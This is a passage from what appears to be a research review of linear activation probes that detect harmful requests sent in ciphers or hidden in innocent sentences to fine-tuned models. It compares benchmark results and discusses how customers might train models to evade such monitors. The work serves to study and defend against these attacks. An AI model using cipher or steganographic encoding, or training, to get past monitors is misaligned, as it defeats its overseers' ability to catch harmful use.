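
and p ≈ 0.28. A customer's model that has learned the code receives the same characters but computes h = (1.8, 1.1, 0.6), which is close to the (2, 1, 0.5) of the request in plain English. Now

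z = (1.2 × 1.8) − (0.5 × 1.1) + (0.8 × 0.6) − 1.0 = 1.09

and p ≈ 0.75. With the review threshold at 0.6, the provider reviews the request only where the model understands it. The low score in the base model does little harm, because a model that can't read the request can't answer it either. A text classifier would have to give the request the same score in both cases.

Part of the hypothesis is almost certainly true. A request affects a model's response only through the model's activations, so if the model responds differently to two encoded requests, its activations for them must also differ. But a linear probe also needs one set of weights w that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, preferably in every code, and a model could represent the distinction in a form that no such weights can detect.

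The example also assumes that a decoded request produces nearly the same activations as plain English. If so, a provider can train the probe on the base model without examples of the code. Otherwise, the provider has to train the probe on known codes and hope that it also works on others.

### One probe for many fine-tuned models

The CIFR benchmark tests a probe trained on known codes. For *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, the CIFR team fine-tuned many copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each on a single dataset. Some learned ordinary skills, such as following general instructions or answering questions about proteins. Seven others each learned a code and how to answer harmful requests in it.

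Three of the codes substitute one letter for another, each with a different key. One turns letters into numbers, and another is a substitution code from a separate family. The remaining two hide the words of a message in innocent-looking sentences. The hypothesis applies only to models that understand their code, so the team checked that each model could use its code by decoding its responses and grading how useful they were to someone with a harmful aim.

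The probe is linear and reads the activations at the last token of the request, from layer 32 of 80. The team trained it on the combined activations of eight fine-tuned models, four with ordinary skills and four with codes. They kept three other codes for testing: a letter substitution with a new key, a new way of hiding words in sentences, and the substitution code from the separate family.

The team compared the probe with self-judgement by the fine-tuned model, a general judge that no customer had trained, and a moderation classifier, which is a small OpenAI model that scores text for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the share of harmful encoded requests that each method detected:

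| Code | In the probe's training? | Probe | Self-judgement | General judge | Moderation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter substitution, key 1 | Yes | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Letter substitution, key 2 | Yes | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Letter substitution, key 3 | No | 96.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Numeric code | Yes | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Substitution from a separate family | No | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
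| Words hidden in sentences, version 1 | Yes | 100% | 87.4% | 45.8% | 0% |
| Words hidden in sentences, version 2 | No | 99.3% | 88.5% | 80.7% | 0.2% |
| Average | | 99.4% | 96.4% | 89.5% | 0.03% |

The moderation classifier missed practically everything, as one would expect of a text classifier that looks for harmful content and doesn't know the code.

The probe had the highest average but wasn't the best method for every code. On the letter substitution with key 3, it missed 3.2% of the requests, while self-judgement missed 0.3% and the general judge missed none. Both of these methods also did slightly better than the probe on the substitution code from the separate family. On the five codes that produce scrambled text, the general judge averaged 100%, self-judgement 99.8% and the probe 99.3%. The probe's overall lead comes entirely from the two codes that hide words in sentences, where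 it averaged 99.7%, compared with 88.0% for self-judgement and 63.3% for the general judge.

The general judge may have done well on scrambled text without decoding any of it. Its instructions listed encoded content as a warning sign and told it to mark anything doubtful as unsafe, so it could flag a scrambled request just because it was scrambled. When the message is hidden in ordinary sentences, the text contains far fewer warning signs, and the probe's access to the activations makes a large difference.

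The general judge was a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024. Current models are far more capable, and a newer judge might detect a pattern in the sentences that the older one missed, so the probe's advantage on hidden words could be smaller today. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied CIFR's method of producing cipher-trained models to newer base models, but it tested a defence that examines training data, so its results don't update the comparison between the probe and the judge.

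### How far the probe's success extends

The CIFR team describes the probe as over 99% accurate and able to generalise to unseen codes. The average supports this, although accuracy on one of the three unseen codes fell below 99%. Oddly, that code came from the family best covered in the probe's training, which included two other keys from the same family. The probe did better on the code from a family that its training didn't cover. Each code appears in only one fine-tuned model, so the weaker result could come from something peculiar to that model rather than from the code. The evidence for generalisation comes from only three models. Each may have received hundreds of requests, but more requests to the same models wouldn't make the evidence much broader.

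The probe also worked on models with ordinary skills that weren't part of its training. Its accuracy was 99.9% for a second protein dataset, 99.6% for a set of general conversations and 100% for exam questions. The tests mixed harmless requests with harmful ones in plain English, so the accuracy figures count both false alarms and missed attacks as errors. The results suggest that training a probe on several fine-tuned models can keep it accurate on new ones, at least when they resemble the old ones.

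The tests on cipher-trained models contained only harmful requests, so we can't tell from them whether the probe responded to the harm or only to the code.

The CIFR team also tested whether the probe depended on a single signal in the activations. The team trained a probe, removed the direction it had used from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this 500 times. The AUROC stayed almost perfect for about the first 100 probes and better than chance until about the 300th. Evidently, many different directions in the activations separate the benchmark's harmful examples from its harmless ones. This gives a provider a choice of probes, but it also means that the two groups of examples differ in many respects, some of which may have little to do with harm.

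The benchmark also covers a narrow range of harm. Its harmful test requests come from AdvBench, a public list of short requests for things like malware or dangerous instructions. A customer's traffic might contain long conversations in which a harmful request depends on something the user wrote several messages earlier. Given Google DeepMind's experience with long prompts, a last-token probe might not handle these conversations as well.

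### The same probe before and after the model learns a code

He and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction that a probe should flag the same text as harmful only when the model reading it understands it. They trained probes for biological weapons on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before it had learned any of their codes. Without changing the probes, they then gave the model encoded requests, once without an adapter and once with an adapter that had taught it the code.

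They used five codes. One substitutes letters, two produce numbers, and two rearrange the letters within each word. The table gives the AUROC for their own probe and the range across all four kinds of probe they tried:

| Code | Their probe, model can't read the code | Their probe, model has learned it | All four probes, model can't read the code | All four probes, model has learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
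| Letter substitution | 61.5% | 98.7% | 57.0–61.7% | 97.8–98.8% |
| Numeric code 1 | 61.3% | 98.0% | 61.2–63.2% | 96.5–98.0% |
| Numeric code 2 | 61.5% | 97.1% | 57.3–61.7% | 96.5–97.1% |
| Rearranged letters 1 | 62.0% | 98.8% | 59.3–64.4% | 98.2–98.9% |
| Rearranged letters 2 | 64.2% | 98.9% | 61.0–67.2% | 98.7–98.9% |

On plain text, their probe reached 99.90%. The headline figure for encoded text is 98.85%, although the detailed results go slightly higher, to 98.94%.

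The encoded requests and the probe were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must come from the adapter. It must have made harmful requests look different from harmless ones in a way the old probe could already detect, because a uniform rise in the scores would have left the AUROC near 60%.

A further check would be to test each model on a code that only another adapter had taught. If the improvement comes entirely from learning to read a particular code, the AUROC should stay near 60%. If it rises, some of the improvement comes from training on encoded text in general.

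*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that the same 8-billion-parameter Llama couldn't decode either of two widely known encodings without extra training. The codes in the probe experiment are less common, so the model probably understood little of them, which would explain the low scores.

A score of about 60% is still somewhat better than chance. This may be because encoding a request can leave its length or punctuation visible, and these may differ between the harmful and harmless examples. Rearranged words also keep all their letters, so a model might recognise a few of them. The second rearranged-letter code had the highest scores without an adapter, up to 67.2%, which is consistent with the probe getting some signal when the model understands part of the text.

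### What an AUROC of 98% leaves out

The drop from 99.90% on plain text to between 97% and 99% on encoded text is a large increase in errors. The probe gives a random harmful case a lower score than a random harmless one in about 1 of every 1,000 comparisons on plain text, but in 11 to 29 of every 1,000 on encoded text, depending on the code.

This matters most at the strict thresholds that a provider would use. In the main biological tests by He and colleagues, a small gain in AUROC went with a large gain at low false-positive rates. An AUROC of 98% on encoded text could therefore go with either good or mediocre performance at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold set on the base model still gives the intended false-positive rate once the model has learned a code.

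The test data may also have been fairly easy. The plain-text score is almost identical to the 99.88% the probe achieved on English examples from a mix of recorded attacks and everyday chat. If the encoded test used the same mix, the probe had to distinguish weapons requests from ordinary conversation. It did much worse at distinguishing them from legitimate biology, and encoding both seems unlikely to make that easier.

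He and colleagues encoded only the user's requests. Detecting harm in a request is useful because the provider can block the exchange before the model writes anything. But some requests look innocent until the model responds, and the experiment did not test how well the probe scores encoded responses.

### Does plain-text training suffice?

The probes worked without any examples of the codes, which suggests that decoded requests produce activations much like those of ordinary text. If so, a provider could use its existing probe on every customer's model.

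A version of CIFR's probe trained only on plain text detected far less in unfamiliar codes, which is a reason for caution. The two experiments differ in many ways, including model size and the subject of the requests. CIFR's probe also scored one token, while He and colleagues combined scores from many tokens and every layer.

The probes' training data may also explain part of the difference. The probes learned from attacks that Anthropic had collected, in which people scattered a harmful request through other material or got the model to disguise its response. These attacks may have taught the probes to rely less on exact wording, though they didn't teach them the five codes. A provider that trained its probe only on direct, plainly worded requests might get worse results.

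The adapters also had different purposes. He and colleagues wanted their models to read and write a code, whereas the CIFR models also learned to give harmful answers in it. Training a model to comply could change how it represents a harmful request, which might weaken a probe that relies on the base model's representation. The CIFR probe had examples from models trained this way, which could help it find a signal that survives the training.

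*Trojan-Speak* is mainly about circumvention, but it also reports that activation probes can substantially improve robustness against customers who fine-tune a model to communicate in code.

### Recovering plain English from encoded reasoning

A probe's score is a single number, so it reveals little about what information the model represents internally. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has produced more direct evidence. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) recovered much of a model's hidden reasoning from its activations, in plain English.

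They used a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its intermediate steps before it answers. They trained it, using an adapter, to write those steps in a letter-substitution code and give the final answer in English. They then asked it 50 harmless questions that each required two intermediate facts. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California.

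The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Fang and Marks decoded its reasoning and, allowing for small misspellings, found the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%. The model had therefore learned to reason in the code fairly well, though with errors.

To read the activations, they used a method called the logit lens. A language model normally turns the list of numbers from its last layer into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that final calculation to the list from an earlier layer:

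probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(U·h at layer ℓ)

Here U is the matrix that the model applies after its last layer to score each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result roughly indicates what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

In the middle and later layers, the most probable token was often the English translation of the word the model was about to finish writing in code. The correct translation was most probable at about layer 58. The model seems to have produced the English word first and converted it to code in the last layers. Other researchers have found something similar in multilingual models, whose middle layers often represent text in terms of one dominant language.

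### From single words to a readable transcript

Fang and Marks then tried to reconstruct whole passages without using knowledge of the code. They took the most probable token at each position and dropped repetitions. One question asked for the capital of the state where the US president of 1905 was born. The raw transcript began "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born" and later contained "Roosevelt", "New York" and the correct answer, "Albany".

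A small language model turned each of these rough transcripts into readable English. A larger one compared the result with the true reasoning and graded their similarity from 0 to 10. As baselines, the larger model also compared two unrelated transcripts with each other, and the true reasoning with the raw encoded text.

Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 added little, but keeping only the tokens that the logit lens identified with high confidence gave a clear improvement. When a probe flags a request as possibly harmful, a provider's investigator could use even a rough transcript to get an idea of what the request was about, which the probe's score doesn't show. The investigator would still need to treat the wording with care, because the small language model can introduce details that weren't in the activations.

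Fang and Marks also ran an experiment that more closely resembles a probe. They gave the model a name such as "Sally Ride" in plain English, saved the activations at the last token, and subtracted activations for unrelated words to get a direction for each person or state. As the model reasoned in code, they measured how closely its activations matched each direction. The match was strongest where the encoded text mentioned the same person or state.

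These plain-English directions worked best at about layer 20, well before the layer where the logit lens was most accurate. A concept can apparently be present in the activations long before the layers that turn it into words. This is consistent with CIFR, where most middle layers worked almost as well as layer 32. A provider therefore shouldn't choose a probe's layer by where the logit lens gives the most readable text.

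This experiment complements the one by He and colleagues because the model was writing in code, not just reading it. It suggests that a probe might also detect harm in an encoded response. But the topics were famous people and American states, so the experiment gives no detection rate for harmful content.

The code was also simple. Fang and Marks couldn't get the openly available models they tried to reason in it without training, but Claude 3.5 Haiku could answer in it when asked. A capable text classifier could probably read that code too, without access to activations. The experiment shows the meaning is present in the activations, but it doesn't test a code that only the fine-tuned model knows.

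Fang and Marks warn that their training method may have favoured this result. They trained the model on encoded versions of its own earlier reasoning and changed it only through a small adapter. Both choices make it easier for the model to keep reasoning as it did before and translate into the code at the end. A code that developed during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, might not correspond as closely to English. The small adapter is realistic for customers' models, though, since most fine-tuning services use one.

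### Codes the model understands poorly or uses differently

The hypothesis is weakest when a model understands a code only partly. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) includes an eight-prompt pilot in which the researchers explained a code in the prompt, without fine-tuning the model. They used a fixed probe for politically sensitive subjects on a Qwen model. The encoded prompts scored about the same as harmless ones through the layers that normally lead the model to refuse, and the probability of a refusal stayed below 2% at every layer.

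The model may not have decoded the prompts by those layers. Or it may have represented their meaning in a direction that the probe didn't measure, which the researchers say their result doesn't rule out. Eight prompts are too few to establish how often either happens. The pilot's result resembles the near-chance scores that He and colleagues got before their model had learned a code.

A text classifier has an advantage when the user explains the code, because it receives the explanation too. It loses that advantage when the customer teaches the code through fine-tuning, but the model is then likely to understand the code better, which helps the probe. The two monitors could therefore cover different cases, although the insurer's chatbot would still be unprotected if a visitor explained a code in a way that the classifier missed and the model only partly understood.

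A model that only partly understands a code may also be less dangerous. The CIFR team compared how well models of different sizes answered science questions in plain text and in code. Small models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama, reasoned poorly in code, and the gap between code and plain text narrowed as models got larger. Yet probes on an 8-billion-parameter model detected harmful requests in code with an AUROC of up to 98.9%. The two experiments used different training, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model may understand a coded request well enough for a probe to detect the harm before it can give a useful answer.

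Even without an encoded request, a model could convey hidden information through its choice between harmless-sounding replies. The CIFR team didn't train or test its probes on this. The request might also be harmless, and a probe for harmful requests would then have nothing to detect. The provider would need to know which differences between the replies carried the message.

Models may also learn to reason inside text that looks innocent. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) finds that this is harder for models to learn than either hiding a finished message in ordinary sentences or reasoning in a visible code (as the model trained by Fang and Marks did). CIFR's hidden-word codes show that a probe can detect a harmful request in innocent-looking sentences, but the model only had to recover a message that someone else had put into them.

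## Do these probes recognise harm, or only the presence of a code?

Every encoded request in CIFR was also harmful, so the probe's 99.4% average detection rate could reflect either property. Harmless requests in code would show which, but the benchmark has none:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Tested on cipher-trained models | **Missing** |
| Plain text | Tested on models with ordinary skills | Tested on models with ordinary skills |

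*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* explicitly does not define harmless use of cipher-trained models. This makes sense if only malicious customers teach models a code, because false alarms would then affect no honest customers. But it leaves open how the probe would treat an honest customer whose data merely resembles a code.

A small example shows why the missing cell matters. Suppose one activation is 1 for harmful text and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for encoded text and 0 otherwise. Compare these two probes:

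harm probe: z = 4 × harm − 2

harm-or-code probe: z = 4 × harm + 4 × code − 2

The harm probe and the harm-or-code probe both give a positive score to every harmful request and −2 to a harmless request in plain text, so they would get the same perfect results in the three cells that CIFR covers. They differ only on a harmless request in code, where the harm probe gives p ≈ 0.12 and the harm-or-code probe gives p ≈ 0.88.

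A probe that detected only codes would catch every request in the seven tests of encoded harm, slightly more than the real probe did, and would flag none of the harmless requests. It would fail only on harmful requests in plain text. CIFR's design includes those, and the real probe was at least 99.6% accurate on the plain-text tests, so it probably detects more than codes.

How far the probe recognises harm itself, beyond the presence of a code, depends on its training data, which the paper describes in two ways. The written algorithm takes harmful examples only from cipher-trained models. If that description is complete, the probe learned from encoded harm and then recognised plain-text harm, which would be good evidence that it responds to harm itself. But one of the paper's experiments starts with a probe trained only on plain text, including harmful examples. If the main probe was also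 trained on those examples, it could have learned to flag anything that is either harmful or encoded.

The results may also depend on the kind of model, because all the encoded requests went to models trained to give harmful answers and all the harmless requests went to models with ordinary skills. An adapter changes the activations for any text, so the probe might partly detect the adapter's training. If so, it could flag a cipher-trained model's response to a harmless message such as "good morning".

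The CIFR team told both judging models, the general judge and the fine-tuned model, to reject encoded messages, so comparing the probes with them doesn't show whether the probes recognise harm or only the presence of a code. The general judge's instructions also included examples of safe content (a cake recipe and a question about the capital of France), but no harmless message in code. All three methods could therefore have scored well partly by detecting codes.

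### A probe for codes can also generalise to new codes

CIFR's probe worked on three codes that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had not just memorised particular codes. It may be detecting harm, but it may instead be detecting something that codes have in common, regardless of the message's content.

In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model is encoding information in its response. They used nine kinds of encoding and eight openly available models. For each model, they trained a probe on eight of the encodings and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each encoding in turn. The average AUROC ranged from 0.975 to 1.000 across models.

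These probes were not detecting harm in general. They flagged none of 1,489 responses to prompts from public safety benchmarks, which included harmful requests in plain text. They also flagged none of 300 worked maths problems, so they were not just detecting difficult tasks.

Across 46 harmless encoding tasks, the false-positive rate was 0% on Qwen 7B, 18.8% on Mistral 7B and 100% on Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Yet the Phi-3.5 probe had a perfect AUROC on encodings left out of its training, so a probe can generalise perfectly to new codes and still flag harmless uses of them.

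The 0% for Qwen may depend on which tasks the team chose. In a smaller test, Revankar and colleagues found that requests to explain an encoding or to write under a formal constraint, such as an acrostic, did trigger the probe.

Their setting also differs from CIFR's because their models wrote in code when a prompt told them to, while CIFR's probe scored requests to models that had learned a code through fine-tuning. The experiment shows that code detection is a possible explanation for CIFR's results on new codes, but doesn't confirm it.

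### When would detecting codes be enough?

The insurer has no obvious reason to teach its claims chatbot a cipher. If the same were true of every customer, real traffic, like CIFR, would contain no harmless requests in code, and a probe that detected codes would be enough to identify the harmful requests in code. The provider could even ban codes in its terms of service and use the probe to enforce the ban. CIFR's probe would be well suited to this because it also detected words hidden in ordinary sentences, which the general judge often missed.

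But some honest customers send text that resembles a code. A hospital might replace patients' details with identifiers, a manufacturer might compress machine logs to save tokens, and a charity might fine-tune a model on a language with few speakers.

| Honest use | How it resembles a code | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Protein sequences | Long strings of letters that look random | CIFR's probe was at least 99.9% accurate on its protein tests |
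| Chemical notation | Letters and symbols with a technical meaning | The probe by He and colleagues did poorly on a test of 50 examples |
| Identifiers and company shorthand | Familiar meanings behind unfamiliar symbols | Neither study has a dedicated test |
| Compressed formats | The model must unpack the text to use it | Neither study has a dedicated test |
| Rare languages | Unfamiliar words for ordinary meanings | He and colleagues tested other languages, but not one newly taught by fine-tuning |

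The protein tests are CIFR's best evidence on this question. Tasks such as predicting a protein's function typically give the model the protein's sequence, so a probe that flagged anything resembling nonsense should have raised many false alarms. However, the probe's training data included one of the two protein datasets, so the probe may have learned to make an exception for proteins.

A protein sequence doesn't stand for a sentence in ordinary language, so it would not trigger the probe if the probe responds to decoding rather than to strange characters. A rare language or a company's shorthand would be a better test because the model has to translate unfamiliar symbols into familiar meanings, as it does with a cipher.

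Revankar and colleagues found that computer code, foreign languages and random-looking text did not trigger their probe on Qwen 7B. This is encouraging for customers with unusual data, but the model already knew how to process those languages and formats, and none was a private format that a customer had taught it.

The chemistry results from He and colleagues are less encouraging. One of their harmless test sets consisted of requests for molecules matching a description, which are usually answered in chemical notation. Their probe's log-space AUROC was 47% to 62% against these requests, depending on the model, but at least 97.9% against ordinary science exam questions. The set had only 50 examples, so a single false alarm changes the false-positive rate by two percentage points. The requests were also close in subject to chemical weapons, which may explain the low scores more than the notation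 does.

If a probe detects only the presence of a code, its alarm gives the provider a reason to ask the customer what the code is for, but not to assume that the customer is doing harm.

### Why did plain-text training fail in one study and work in another?

A probe trained only on plain text cannot learn to treat encoding as a sign of harm. If it still detects encoded harmful requests, it must be responding to something they share with plain ones. The two studies that tested this got opposite results.

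The CIFR team found that such a probe had limited ability to detect harm in unfamiliar codes. Adding one family of codes to its training data greatly improved detection, and each further family brought a smaller gain. The team concluded that the probe was learning a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the code. But every encoded example in the training data was harmful, so the probe could instead have learned from the first family that codes are a sign of harm. Either explanation would account for a large gain from the first family and smaller gains from later ones.

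By contrast, the probes that He and colleagues trained on the base model worked on encoded requests without retraining. The two studies differ in at least five ways that might explain the disagreement.

Model size is an unlikely cause. CIFR used the larger model, and larger models reason better in encoded text, so the hidden meaning should have been clearer rather than fainter in CIFR's activations.

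The subject matter could explain more, because He et al. trained and tested their probes on a single subject, while CIFR's test requests cover several. A probe for one subject can succeed by recognising the subject, even if it can't recognise harm more generally.

Plain-text probes can fail on unfamiliar kinds of harmful request even when no code is involved. Wang and colleagues trained last-token probes on Llama 3.1 70B, the model in CIFR, and tested them on AdvBench, the source of CIFR's harmful test requests. When the requests were in plain English, one probe detected 16.7% of them and another detected 0.4%. If CIFR's plain-text probe had the same weakness, its failure might have little to do with codes. But CIFR's full probe did well on plain-text tests, so this explanation is less likely.

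The choice of tokens may matter too, since CIFR's probe used only the last one. He and colleagues tested four probes, and the two that didn't group tokens into short windows transferred about as well as the two that did. Transfer therefore didn't depend on windows, but it may have depended on reading more than one token. When Revankar and colleagues scored only the last token of encoded responses in realistic attacks, their probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.93 to between 0.37 and 0.76.

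The remaining difference is in the harmless examples and how the studies used them. He and colleagues reported AUROC, while the CIFR experiment reported accuracy, which depends on a threshold. If a plain-text probe gives every harmful request in code a score of 0.4 and every harmless request in code a score of 0.1, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it detects none of the harmful requests. CIFR's plain-text probe might have failed in this way, but we can't check without harmless requests in code.

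Thresholds can shift this much even in plain English. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. A shifted threshold, along with the difference in subject matter and tokens, could therefore plausibly explain at least part of the disagreement.

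### Did He and colleagues encode their harmless examples too?

If He and colleagues encoded only the harmful requests, their probes might have benefited from the difference between encoded and plain text. If they also encoded the harmless requests, detecting the code couldn't have helped the probes separate the two groups, and the experiment tests the condition missing from CIFR.

Their appendix describes applying each code to "user-turn text" and doesn't explicitly mention the harmless examples. The results suggest that the team encoded those too. Before the model had learned a code, all four probes did only slightly better than chance. If only the harmful requests had been in code, the two groups of text would have been very different, and at least some of the 20 results would probably have been much further above or below 50%.

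The models' training also fits this reading. The team taught the models each code using ordinary conversations, with both the user's messages and the responses encoded, so the models had learned to use the codes for harmless purposes.

If the harmful and harmless requests were both in code, this result is the best evidence that a probe can respond to the meaning of an encoded request. It is weaker evidence that the probe responds to harm. The harmless requests may have come from everyday chat, in which case a probe that only recognised biology would also have done well. A harder test would use encoded versions of legitimate biology conversations as the harmless requests.

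### What do a hundred directions show?

The CIFR team presents its experiment on repeatedly removing directions as evidence about how the model represents harm. After training a probe with weights w, the team removed the part of each activation list h that lay along w:

h_new = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

This makes w·h_new equal to 0 for every example, so the next probe has to use a direction perpendicular to w. About 100 probes in a row still worked, so the team concluded that harm occupies a subspace with many dimensions, and that a probe using just one direction might miss harm represented in another.

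*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, which gave 55 directions, and found high accuracy across them. Each direction separates a different kind of harm from everyday instructions, whereas CIFR's directions all separate the same two groups. The study also used only ten prompts per subcategory, so its probes may have recognised the prompts' subject matter more than their harmfulness.

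An alternative explanation is that the requests in CIFR's two groups differ in script, length and subject as well as harm, and went to models with different training. Each of these differences could give a probe another direction to use after the team had removed the previous ones, so many of the hundred successful directions might have nothing to do with harm.

The number also depends on how the probes choose their directions. Suppose the average activations of the two groups differ by (3, 1), and the first probe uses w = (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (0, 1), so a second probe can still separate the groups if the second entry varies little within each group. If the first probe had used (3, 1) instead, removing that direction would have left no difference in averages for a second linear probe to use. The same activations can appear to contain one useful direction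 or several, so the count of 100 doesn't measure how many dimensions harm has.

The CIFR team also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model responds. Strong steering made the model start to comply with a harmful request it normally refused, but did not meaningfully change its answer to a harmless question. The team took this as evidence that the directions affect the model's behaviour.

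In the published examples, though, steering the activations strongly in either of two opposite directions could weaken the refusal. If a direction represented harm, steering one way should have made the request seem more harmful and the refusal firmer. This suggests that a large change to the activations may disrupt refusals whatever its direction. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show whether the probe's directions have a special effect.

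Steering results don't reliably show how good a probe is. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned models, cites work showing that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best direction for changing it.

### Experiments that would decide

The most direct experiment is to fill the missing cell. The CIFR team used harmless prompts when it first taught its models their codes, so suitable material already exists. Testing plain-text requests on the same models, and using some models that learned a code only from harmless examples, would separate the three explanations:

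| Test | Score if the probe detects harm | Score if it detects codes | Score if it detects a model's harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request in code, to a CIFR cipher-trained model | Low | High | High |
| Harmless request in plain text, to the same model | Low | Low | High |
| Harmful request in code, to a model that learned the code from harmless examples | High | High | Low |

The answer may be a mixture, which average scores from a single cipher-trained model can reveal:

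effect of harm = average z for harmful encoded requests − average z for harmless encoded requests

effect of code = average z for harmless encoded requests − average z for harmless plain requests

If the three averages were 3, 2 and −2, harm would account for 1 point and the code for 4. The probe would still respond to harm, but an honest customer's encoded text would get nearly the same score as an attack.

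The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones as closely as possible. Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites of harmful prompts would be useful. Encoding both versions and sending them to the same model would keep the code, sentence structure and approximate length the same. *Position* used a similar design to test deception probes, with honest examples that kept the surface features of deceptive ones. The probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation.

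Another experiment would train the probe on harmless encoded examples too, then test it on an unfamiliar code. The probe could no longer succeed by treating all codes as harmful, so a high detection rate with few false alarms would be strong evidence that it recognises harm. When Revankar and colleagues added 200 harmless explanations of encodings to their Mistral probe's calibration examples, its false-positive rate fell from 18.8% to about 5%. Their results on Phi-3.5 suggest that a linear probe may not distinguish harm from the mere presence of a code in every model.

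Each test also needs a comparison with methods that don't use the model's processing of the text. Revankar and colleagues trained a classifier on six simple features, including a text's length and its proportion of digits. It got an AUROC of 0.816 on encodings left out of training, compared with 0.997 for their probe. They also tested a related probe at the embedding step, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with the others. Its AUROC was 1.000, but fell to 0.5, which is chance level, when they matched the last tokens and the sensitive details across the two groups. CIFR's probe also uses the last token, so the same check would show whether it relies on how encoded requests end.

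To test whether the hundred directions are specific to harm, one could repeat the removal experiment with labels unrelated to harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used 38 control directions, based on properties like a prompt's length or whether it began with "How", to check whether the safety direction was unusual. The safety direction rotated about as much during distillation as the controls did. In CIFR, the labels could separate protein questions from general conversation, or one code from another. If those groups could also be separated along about a hundred directions, the original result would not be specific to harm.

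## What if a customer trains the model to avoid the monitor?

The researchers who ran the experiments on encoded text taught models a code but did not try to get past a probe. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* lists the lack of adaptive attacks among its limitations, and He and colleagues describe their threat model as largely static. Neither study tested messages that a model hides in its choice among harmless phrasings. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) review earlier research which found that training can teach a model to lower a monitor's score while keeping the unwanted behaviour. The high detection rates may therefore not hold for a customer who tries to avoid the probe.

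### What each side controls

Fine-tuning lets a customer influence the weights that determine which activations a text produces, while someone who can only send prompts controls only the text. In the probe's formula, z = w·h + b, the provider chooses w and b, but the activations h come from a model that the customer's examples have changed. A text classifier doesn't have this problem because it reads text rather than the model's activations.

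| Stage | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Writes the examples and picks some settings, such as the learning rate | Supplies the base model, runs the training and can add safety examples of its own |
| Monitoring | Chooses the text of the requests | Chooses the probe, its layer and its threshold |
| Afterwards | Can submit another training job | Can refit the probe and compare the new model with the base model |

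The customer can influence h only indirectly. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only to produce the tokens in the sample responses, and the customer normally sees neither the activations nor the probe's scores. For the model to answer usefully, its activations must still represent what a request means, but training might move that information to where the probe gives it little weight, as ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does by accident.

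The provider has the advantage of acting last, because the weights stay fixed once training ends and the provider can examine the finished model before choosing a probe. A customer who wants to respond has to submit another fine-tuning job, and the provider can examine that model too.

### When a probe guides the training

Wehner and Fritz trained a model to get low scores from a toxicity probe, aiming to make the model less toxic, and measured how this affected the probe's accuracy. They used a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model without safety training and asked it to respond to toxic online comments. A text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or harmless, and they trained each probe on the average activations of 500 responses.

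They trained the model in two ways. In preference training, the model wrote five responses to each comment and learned to prefer the one with the lowest toxicity score to the one with the highest. The scores came from one probe, ten probes or, for comparison, the text classifier. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from toxic comments while a penalty discouraged activations that a probe scored as toxic. They compared this with a run that had no penalty.

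Wehner and Fritz then tested three groups of probes on the trained models. The original probes had been used in training, the held-out probes had not, and the fresh probes were fitted to the trained model's activations. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses afterwards | AUROC, original probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
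|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | Not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training against a probe did little damage to that probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to keep distinguishing toxic from harmless responses to learn which ones to prefer. Surprisingly, the run that used the text classifier and no probe did the most damage.

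The supervised runs are a closer parallel to a hostile customer, because they trained the model towards toxic writing while penalising high probe scores. When the penalty used one probe, the original probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Fresh probes reached 0.973, so refitting recovered nearly all of this small loss.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining consistently restores high accuracy, but their table shows that fresh probes did worse than the held-out ones after preference training with the text classifier. The fresh probes may have had too few toxic examples to learn from, since only 11% of that model's responses were toxic.

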